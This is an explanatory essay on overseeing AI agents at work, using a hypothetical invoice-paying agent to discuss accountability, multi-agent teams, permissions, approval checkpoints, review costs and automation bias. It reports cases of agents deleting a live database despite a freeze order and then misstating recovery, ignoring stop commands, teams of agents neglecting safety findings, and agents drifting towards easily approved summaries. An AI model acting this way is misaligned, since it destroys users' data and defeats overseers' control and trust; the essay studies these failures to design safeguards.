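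Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse but objects to treating those actions as the whole explanation. The argument is based on a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, so it shows how an operator can end up being blamed but not how often that happens.

The clerk who approved the forged invoice is in a similar position if the screen gave no sign of the changed bank account. Dismissing the clerk would not fix the problem, because a replacement would see the same screen. Before making anyone accountable for an agent, a company should check that this person can see what the agent did, get its limits changed, and stop it. IMDA's description of the PwC case does not identify who can switch the application off, which leaves some doubt on this point.

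### When agents hand work to other agents

The invoice company might later replace its agent with a team: one to read invoices, one to match them to orders, and one to pay. Using a team lets a company give each agent fewer permissions. But IMDA warns that a mistake in one step can grow in later ones, and that testing each agent separately may not predict how they behave together. For example, the reading agent could leave checking the bank account to the matching agent, which might leave it to the paying agent.

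Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether agents neglect shared duties in this way. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager agent and eight coding agents, all running on the same model. The manager split the project into eight parts and gave one to each coder, and the coders could not message each other. The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

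One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both requirements, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

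Teams of agents usually gave up more safety than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from how the same team did on a different job.

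The researchers attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they found fewer dangerous results. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes to the team. Reviews by other agents did not close the sepsis gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to modify any file, worked much better. The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead with a document in which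 the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work.

The table shows the average gain in sepsis cases caught compared with the ordinary team, and how much of that gain disappears when the researchers account for whether any agent tested the complete program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
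|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead seems to work by having an agent check and repair the whole program, while the document makes agents more cautious about their own parts. These percentages come from a statistical model, so they are weaker evidence about causes than the direct comparisons between teams. Another Claude model also judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested, discovered or fixed anything. In the recommender task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. For Opus 4.6, even the combined remedy left the team 8 points behind the single agent.

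A third set of tests, on consulting proposals, gave some support for having a lead. With Opus 4.1, teams with an independent ethics lead who had authority over the other members scored higher on an ethics rating than a single consultant agent. The study used only Anthropic models, and its two programming tasks forced a conflict between goals that a company might be able to avoid.

The results fit the matrix's rule of one accountable person quite well. Giving the duty to one agent with the power to act had a large effect, while spreading it over everyone had little. However, the lead in these experiments was an AI agent. In the invoice company, a lead agent could make sure that some agent compares the bank accounts, but the payments manager would still be accountable if none did.

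### Whether agents need new management methods

In 2025, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the consultancy BCG asked a panel of invited experts whether agentic AI calls for new management approaches, and 69% agreed while 25% resisted the idea. These figures do not represent managers in general.

The best argument for new methods is that existing ones suit either machines or employees. A company can test a machine once because the machine does the same thing every time. It can give an employee general instructions because the employee understands the purpose of the work and has something to lose. An agent uses judgement as an employee does, but it bears no consequences, works too fast for a supervisor to follow, and may behave differently after a vendor's update. The findings on teams strengthen this argument because they suggest that approving each agent before launch can miss problems that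 appear only when the agents work together.

Those who disagree can reply that companies have long been responsible for actions their managers could not predict or watch, including those of employees, contractors and automated trading programs. Companies control such risks with spending limits, separation of duties, audits and named owners, all of which can apply to agents. The remedy that worked best for the teams of agents, a written standard and someone in charge, is also ordinary management practice. The MAS guidelines give this view some support. The Business Times reports that financial institutions may use their existing governance structures if these provide adequate oversight, without setting up a special AI committee.

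The reply is persuasive about who should answer for an agent, since agents do not require a new kind of accountability. It is weaker on how the responsible person finds out what the agent is doing. A payments manager can learn about a clerk's work by talking to the clerk and looking at a few files, but needs logs, repeated tests and automatic alerts to follow an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day. MAS plans to consult the financial sector in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance.

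### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that a company can fairly hold anyone accountable for what an agent does, however carefully it fills in a responsibility matrix. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People are normally morally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. If a machine's behaviour comes from its own learning, its makers and users may have had neither control nor foresight, in which case nobody is morally responsible for the harm.

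Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that a person can close part of the gap by volunteering to be answerable, which means accepting a duty to explain their conduct and reasons. Volunteering does not change whether they can fairly be blamed, because blame depends on fault. A person can take on answerability by declaring it, either before or after the harm. The accountable column of a responsibility matrix can work as such a declaration. By accepting the role, the payments manager agrees to explain a bad payment, but does not agree to take the blame for one that no reasonable precaution would have stopped.

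In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener later went further and denied that the gap is the right way to describe the problem. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. Kiener's example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but he would wrong the parents if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. He owes them an acknowledgement and an account of what happened.

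Applied to AI, this standard makes many people answerable, including engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. Other philosophers reject it because they think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and Kiener presents it as the best explanation of such cases but does not claim to have proved it. If the standard is correct, a company has too many people who owe an answer. The supplier whose £14,000 went astray does not want partial accounts from an engineer, a clerk and a software vendor. The company can use the matrix to decide who must collect those accounts and give the supplier a complete one.

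### A formal argument that accountability can run out

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue mathematically that some arrangements of people and AI agents leave responsibility that nobody can fairly bear. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares, which can go to people or agents, and set four conditions for a legitimate division:

1. Only participants whose actions contributed to the outcome have a share.
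2. No participant's share is larger than the probability with which that participant could have predicted the outcome.
3. At least one participant has a share above some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to feedback loops, in which an agent's output influences a person and the person's response influences the agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure the agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers: how much of its behaviour its supervisor would not approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, autonomy is 0.72.

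The proof then shows that nobody in the loop can predict certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above one minus its autonomy. With an autonomy of 0.72, that limit is 28%. By the condition on prediction, nobody's share can exceed 28% either. If the loop consists of one clerk and one agent, their shares add up to at most 56%, and at least 44% belongs to nobody.

In general, if the smallest loop has *n* members and the least autonomous agent in such loops has autonomy *a*, the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). That is less than 100% whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the threshold that gives the paper its title. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and about 0.67 for a loop of three. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, extra audits or oversight boards cannot help unless they also reduce the agent's autonomy.

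The theorem does not currently apply to the invoice company, because the agent proposes a payment, the clerk decides, and the agent does not adapt to the decision. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that without such a feedback loop, a legitimate division of responsibility exists at any level of autonomy. They checked their results on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which tests whether the mathematics is consistent but not whether real companies behave like the model.

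The condition on prediction is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a driver takes a 1% risk of a crash by overtaking on a bend, and crashes with nobody else contributing. The condition caps the driver's share of responsibility at 1%, so nobody is responsible for the other 99%, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result by assuming that, below their threshold, the contributors' abilities to predict the outcome add up to at least 100%. Most people would instead drop the condition and hold the driver fully responsible.

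A company drops the requirement that people answer only for what they could have predicted when it makes the payments manager accountable for payments that the manager could not have predicted one by one. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that their impossibility result no longer holds if a group can be responsible together, as some ethical traditions allow.

Their practical advice does not depend on the disputed condition. They recommend that agents not observe and adapt to their reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. An invoice agent that did so might start leaving out the comparison of bank accounts because clerks approve payments faster without it, even though nobody at the company had decided that it should.

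## Where people approve, watch or stop an agent's work

The payments manager is accountable for 1,000 payments a day but can look at only a few of them, so the company has to decide in advance what the agent may do alone and what must wait for a person. It makes sense to set the agent's permissions before deciding which actions need approval, because an agent that can do little damage needs fewer people to check it.

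### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

The company can start by listing the agent's actions and asking, for each one, how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. IMDA lists both as factors in how severe a failure is. An agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but nobody can recall an email that has reached a customer.

Before Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, used an agent for IT requests, it scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, its reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step, according to IMDA. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were minor and fully reversible. The agent settles these with the employee who asked, and a reviewer regularly audits some of them. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, the agent proposes a fix and an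 engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

The invoice agent's riskiest action may be changing a supplier's stored bank details rather than making a payment. The change looks like clerical work, and a clerk can reverse it in seconds, but if the new details are wrong, every payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account until someone corrects them.

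A company can also make an action easier to reverse. If the agent's payments wait in a queue that goes to the bank at 4 p.m., anyone who spots a fraudulent one before then can cancel it. The delay makes little difference when suppliers allow 30 days for payment.

### Permissions

Security specialists recommend "least privilege", or giving each agent only the tools and data its task requires. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. PwC's *AI agents as workforce counterparts* (2026) recommends that an agent's credentials expire. When one agent calls another, the narrower permissions should apply, so that an agent cannot gain access by delegating.

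The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

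The invoice company could limit this risk by designing the payment tool to accept only a supplier number and an amount, and to take the bank account from the company's own records. A forged invoice could then not redirect the money, even if the agent accepted it as genuine. The agent would not have permission to edit those records, so a fraudster would have to persuade an employee to change them. Suppliers' bank details change rarely enough that a clerk could phone the supplier to confirm each change, using a number already on file.

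Limits on totals also matter. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises a maximum total transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside what the director has authorised, according to IMDA. A daily maximum on unreviewed payments would limit the invoice company's losses in the same way.

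### Written instructions and enforced limits

A company can write "never pay a new bank account" in the agent's instructions, and the model will usually comply. The company can also build the rule into the payment system, which will block the transfer whatever the model produces. IMDA prefers limits enforced by the system, especially for higher-risk actions, because agents may bypass or "forget" written instructions.

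In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application on Replit, a platform where users describe software and an AI agent writes it. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's account, repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he restored it. The data was real, but the application was only a demo, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, which put the loss at about 100 hours of work.

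The warnings failed because nothing enforced them. Replit used a single database for previews, testing and live data, so the access the agent needed for ordinary development also let it delete live records. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

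According to Replit's *Production Databases*, the agent can no longer modify the live database. It can still change the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a column, and Replit applies those changes to the live database when the user publishes. Publishing is therefore the checkpoint, and a user who skips the preview could still lose data. SaaStr also doubted that the planning mode enforces a freeze.

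Written instructions are still useful for rules that are hard to express in code, such as questioning an invoice whose description seems odd for that supplier. IMDA advises more monitoring or human review where a company relies on these instructions.

### Choosing checkpoints

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, unusual behaviour, and anything else the user wants to be asked about. Read strictly, this would require a clerk to approve all 1,000 invoices, which conflicts with IMDA's own view that continuous oversight becomes impractical at scale.

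The company can ease the conflict by holding payments in a queue and using the rule on unusual behaviour. It could require approval when a bank account is new, when an invoice is for more than the purchase order, or when several invoices fall just below the limit. The twenty forged invoices for £9,500 each would then go to a clerk for approval.

Engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent use a coding agent called CodeBuddy, which has a different approval rule for each type of action. It can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a command on the computer can be permanent for a project or a particular command. Teams can loosen the rules for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems.

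Permanent approvals reduce interruptions, but an agent could reuse an approved type of command for something harmful. CodeBuddy therefore monitors commands as they run and asks again if one looks suspicious. For example, it might ask again if a user approved a command that fetches documentation and a later version also writes an unexpected file. This monitoring is important because approval to run a command lasts longer than approval to edit a file, even though commands can do more damage.

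Even well-placed checkpoints can miss harm that builds up over many steps. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that people approve individual operations, while the damage comes from the combined outcome. An approval record could list 47 approved steps without showing their combined effect.

One remedy is to ask for approval of a plan or a total. The clerk could approve a list of the day's payments grouped by recipient, which would make twenty payments to one new account obvious. Some evidence suggests that people examine plans more closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of requests for a single action. Some of the difference may arise because a plan contains more to disagree about.

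### What the approver sees and can do

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and stating the risk, because people struggle to interpret long logs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a compact "evidence packet" for each figure that software extracts from a financial document, containing the figure, an image of its source, the software's confidence, and the results of any consistency checks. Lonkar also argues that a good average score should not make up for an error in a critical field. A screen that showed the forged invoice as a "96% match" would break this rule, because the mismatch could be in the bank account. A better screen would put the changed account at the top.

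CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language. For example, it describes a database backup command as saving a compressed copy under today's date and leaving the original unchanged. This makes the request easier to understand, but the explanation comes from the system whose action the person is checking.

The approver also needs suitable ways to respond. IMDA suggests a simple approve-or-reject choice for routine actions, the option to edit the plan for complex ones, and a written justification for high-risk ones. The wording of the justification field can affect whether the approver does the check. A clerk can type "looks fine" in a box marked "reason", but a box that asks whom they phoned about the new bank account is harder to fill in without making the call. Lonkar would also let reviewers escalate unclear cases, which helps a clerk who has doubts but no proof.

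X0PA, a recruitment software company, uses agents to score and rank job applicants, but recruiters and hiring managers decide on the shortlist and the final selection, according to IMDA. They see the scores and the reasons for the ranking, and can override the scores. Their training covers cases where the agents tend to make mistakes, such as applicants with unusual career paths or little recorded history.

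A ranking can still limit what the recruiter notices. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 300 applications will miss a good candidate in 200th place, so the recruiter should also see some low-ranked applications. PwC similarly says that an agent can shape managers' decisions by selecting what they see. It recommends that company policy bar agents from making hiring, promotion, disciplinary and dismissal decisions on their own.

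### Alerts, stopping and blocking by default

The company can set alerts for actions that need no approval. IMDA suggests triggers such as attempts at unauthorised access, repeated failed uses of a tool, and statistically unusual behaviour. Each type of alert needs a planned response. A minor one can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should pause the agent until someone has looked into it.

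Without an automatic pause, an alert may come too late. An agent that makes 1,000 payments in an eight-hour day makes about two a minute. If the payments manager takes half an hour to respond, about 60 more payments go out.

People should be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who instructed an email agent to suggest deletions but take no action until told. The agent lost that instruction from its memory and began deleting messages in bulk. It continued despite stop commands from the researcher's phone, until the researcher ended the process manually.

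*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers the authority to revoke an agent's access to tools, cancel pending actions, and switch the work to manual. At the invoice company, the surest way to stop the agent would be to withdraw its bank credentials. Switching to manual work requires staff who still know how to pay invoices, and IMDA warns that people can lose such skills once agents take over.

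IMDA advises blocking an action by default if no approver is available, or if an agent attempts something new for which the company has no approval policy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. After the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system refers the matter to a person, and it ends the process if nobody is available.

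At the invoice company, a £14,000 payment would wait if the clerk were ill, and a deputy would take over after a set time. If the system instead approved payments after 24 hours of silence, a fraudster could get invoices paid by sending them on a Friday evening. For some agents, though, waiting can be riskier than acting. An agent that freezes stolen bank cards should probably act first and ask for approval afterwards.

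### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing all 1,000 invoices at three minutes each would take 50 hours a day, the work of nearly seven clerks. If a clerk costs £40 an hour, each review costs £2.

A review is worth its cost when

p × L × q > c

where p is the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, L is the loss if the error goes through, q is the reviewer's catch rate, and c is the cost of the review. Multiplying the first three gives the average loss that one review prevents. This is a version of the cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to a 1977 paper by Murphy. The basic model has no q, because it assumes that a review always prevents the loss.

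Suppose 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong and each error loses the whole value of the invoice. For a £2,000 invoice, a reviewer who catches half the errors prevents an average loss of 0.01 × £2,000 × 0.5 = £10. After the £2 cost of the review, the company gains £8. A reviewer who catches a tenth of the errors prevents an average loss of only £2, so the company breaks even.

Dividing both sides of the rule by p × q gives the invoice value above which a review pays:

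L > c / (p × q)

| Catch rate | Average loss prevented on a £2,000 invoice | Gain after the £2 cost | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £10 | £8 | £400 |
| 10% | £2 | £0 | £2,000 |

On these figures, the company's £10,000 limit is much too high. With a catch rate of 50%, it would be right only if the agent made one error in every 2,500 invoices. The limit would also make more sense if a typical error lost the company only part of the invoice's value.

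A better rule would use a different error rate p for each kind of invoice. If 20% of invoices with a changed bank account are fraudulent and reviewers catch half of them, reviewing pays for itself on invoices above £20. If only 0.1% of repeat invoices to a known account are wrong, reviewing at the same catch rate pays for itself only above £4,000.

A quick check can also be worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model as a reviewer of drafts that contained planted errors. Checking every line took nine lookups, but a single lookup found about a third of the errors. That was twice as many as a random lookup would have found, because the reviewer could guess where errors were likely. At the invoice company, a 30-second check of the bank account would cost about 33p. If it caught just 20% of errors, it would save more than it cost on invoices above about £167.

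### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers sometimes reject correct proposals. Suppose the clerk rejects 2% of correct invoices, and each of these mistakes costs £30 in late fees and staff time. This adds about 60p to the average cost of a review and raises the thresholds to roughly £520 and £2,600.

Reviews also delay other work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers' work as a queue, where every extra minute spent on one item makes the others wait. As delays become more harmful, an item needs a higher chance of error to justify a review. An invoice worth checking on a quiet morning may not be worth checking at the busy end of the month, but a fraudster might learn to send forgeries then.

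Errors can spread when an agent relies on its own earlier work, for example by reusing a wrong match between a supplier and an account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed. In the model, a company should review every action if the average harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and none if the harm is lower and errors do not spread. If the harm is lower but errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one example, where the harm is a third of the review cost, the company should review about a fifth of actions.

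The formula also includes only the company's own losses. A supplier who waits two weeks for payment, or an applicant the agent wrongly rejects, suffers a loss that may never appear in the company's accounts. Where the law requires human oversight, the company must provide it even if it isn't worthwhile under the formula.

### Four forms of review

A company can have people approve every action, check a sample afterwards, or look only at exceptions. It can also use other agents as monitors. The table compares these options for 1,000 invoices a day, assuming each human review takes three minutes.

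| Form of review | Staff time per day | Can it stop a bad payment? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every payment | 50 hours | Yes | Cost, delay and tired reviewers |
| Check a random 5% afterwards | 2.5 hours | No, but it can prevent repeats | Finds few individual errors |
| Review flagged payments only | 2.5 hours if 50 are flagged | Yes, if flagged | Misses errors that no flag covers |
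| Use a monitoring agent | Only the cases it refers to staff | Yes, if detected | May share the first agent's blind spots |

Sampling mainly measures the agent's error rate, and showing that the rate is low takes many cases. If a reviewer finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen payments, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. If the reviewer catches just half the errors, that limit rises to about 2%.

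Reviewing only flagged exceptions puts staff time where problems are likely, but it misses problems that aren't flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this approach for food assistance payments in the United States. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, adding ordinary review raised the number from 21 to 27, because the AI could not detect some types of error. The invoice company should therefore review its flagged payments and also a sample of the rest.

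Emre Kazim argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) that people cannot follow decisions made at machine speed, so they should set the rules and let an independent AI system monitor agents and enforce them. Kazim has a commercial interest in this argument as co-chief executive of Holistic AI, an AI governance company.

According to Anthropic, the automated reviewer for Claude Code immediately allows harmless actions, such as reading files, and edits within the project, which users can undo. A separate model checks everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that they cannot influence its decisions. It also doesn't receive the documents and web pages the agent reads, which may contain instructions planted by attackers. In tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.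 It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, mostly because it wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

A monitoring agent for invoices would need similar separation. It should compare the bank account with the company's records itself and not rely on the paying agent's summary. The system could pass it only the account number, so that instructions planted elsewhere in the invoice don't reach it. For this check, though, a fixed rule would be cheaper and more reliable than a second agent.

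### Letting agents decide alone

The case for removing human approval is strongest where the agent is more accurate than the people checking it. If the invoice agent's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, it would make about one bad payment a day. A clerk who caught half the errors but wrongly rejected 2% of correct invoices would stop one bad payment every two days and block about 20 good ones a day.

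Automated reviewers may also outperform human ones. In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the company's automated reviewer blocked 89%. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than people who were. After the test, Anthropic made automated review the default on most of its plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

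An average error rate can also be misleading. Fraudsters choose invoices that the agent is likely to pay, so its record on ordinary invoices may not predict how it handles theirs. An agent could also misread every invoice in a supplier's new format on the same day, while a clerk might make a single mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out paying invoices without supervision.

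*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) offers a more flexible standard, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners. It proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an agent's authority should match the controls around it, since too much authority creates risk and too little creates needless friction. Under this standard, the invoice agent could make small payments to known accounts on its own, provided that the system enforced a daily maximum and staff kept checking a random sample. Without the sample, nobody would know whether the agent was still accurate.

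## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's errors

A human check is worth paying for only if the reviewer notices errors. The calculations for the invoice company assumed catch rates of 50% and 10%. Real rates can be close to 10%; in Anthropic's test, human testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call oversight effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe. It can do so through handover, error detection or synergy. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means spotting bad output and deciding whether to override it. A clerk who approves payments above £10,000, for example, is there to detect errors. Synergy is the most demanding because the person and the system must do better together than either would alone, which also requires the person to leave correct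 output unchanged. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can add errors and create an illusion of control.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with scores suggested by an AI system. When the suggested score was wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. People who see a recommendation before forming their own view also tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring.

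Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from repeatedly answering the same kind of request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who stop looking closely at what they approve because the agent keeps asking. Rare errors make the problem worse. If 1% of invoices are wrong, a clerk learns that approving is nearly always right.

Reviewers also lose context. A clerk who pays invoices by hand learns which suppliers split their orders and which have recently changed banks. A clerk who sees only the agent's proposals has to piece that knowledge together for each case, usually in a minute or two. Over time, the clerk may lose the skill of checking invoices.

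### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate whatever they can and leave operators with the remaining tasks, which are often the hardest. Operators then get less practice, so they are least prepared when the system fails. She also found it ironic that companies ask operators to check a machine that was installed because it did the job better than they did. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) quotes the paper: "The human monitor has been given an impossible task."

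Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, messages and actions than a person can read, so the person skims and approves. Skimming gives them little practice in judging the work, which makes the next review weaker. The developer may then count approvals as success when training the system, which can teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. The invoice company could cause the same problem without training a model, by rewriting the agent's instructions to get more of its proposals approved.

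This position paper by Mitchell and colleagues has no experiment of its own. It cites studies of lost skills, developers' accounts of their own inattention, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of this evidence is about people who use AI for their own work, and it does not establish how much less often a payment clerk catches errors after a year of approvals.

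They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions while its plan is already running. The second is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. They agree that such tools are needed, but say that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface fully eliminates the fatigue of long sessions. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on future advances, and that training on human approval is a poor way to achieve them if the people approving are tired.

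Automation can improve the company's results even if it makes reviewers less careful. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the clerks become complacent and catch only 10% of errors instead of 50%. If they review all 1,000 daily payments, the number of bad payments that get through falls from about five a day to about one. The danger is greater for unusual cases, such as a new kind of fraud, where the agent's error rate is still high and the clerks are out of practice.

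### Hiring and lending with biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a proxy for job performance. They also received money that they could return to a lender, as a proxy for repaying a loan.

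The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system: a "generic" kind that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, and a "fair" kind that ignored both. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair system and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind of system they had, and warned users of the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Everyone's pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant had done.

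The professionals were equally likely to follow fair and discriminatory advice, but followed neither very often. Even when the system clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers therefore report algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the system.

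The biased advice still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic system, they discriminated against women instead. With the fair system, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The reviewers rejected nearly half of the AI's clear recommendations, but small influences in the same direction across thousands of choices were enough to shift the totals. A company that saw this rejection rate might have concluded that its oversight was working well.

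In its summary of the experiment, the EDPS adds that employees put their company's interests ahead of fairness. That finding is less secure than the others because it comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers. The choices in the experiment also had low stakes, with average payments of about €4 to €6.

A University of Washington experiment points more towards automation bias. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI suggestions. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so following the suggestions had no downside for participants, which may explain some of the difference from the European result.

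### Questions with a right answer

There is a correct answer to whether an invoice is forged, but not to whom a company should hire. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions that have correct answers, covering knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and the detection of deception. More than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered them.

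In the main comparison, on 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of the human raters was right 49.9% of the time. The majority answer was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which is less than a third of the model's errors. The reverse happened on about 28% of questions, so replacing the model's answers with the majority answers would have introduced about three errors for every one it fixed.

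Xu and colleagues tested a system that passed a question to people only when the model was unsure. Accuracy rose to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study. The method failed largely because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was uninformative. A company that sends invoices to a clerk whenever its agent reports low confidence could have the same problem.

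People in the study also saw the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on 122 questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. The suggestions mostly led people to accept correct answers and did little to help them catch errors.

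These raters were not experts. A clerk who knows the suppliers would probably do better on invoices than a member of the public does on graduate-level science. But GPT-5-mini is far weaker than the best current models, which make fewer errors for reviewers to find.

### How developers check agents

In experiments, reviewers judge a single decision, while an agent's work can run to dozens of steps. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers spent most of their effort setting limits, planning the task with the agent and reviewing the result. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, possibly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

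Some reviewed very carefully, and one read and approved every line. Many relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

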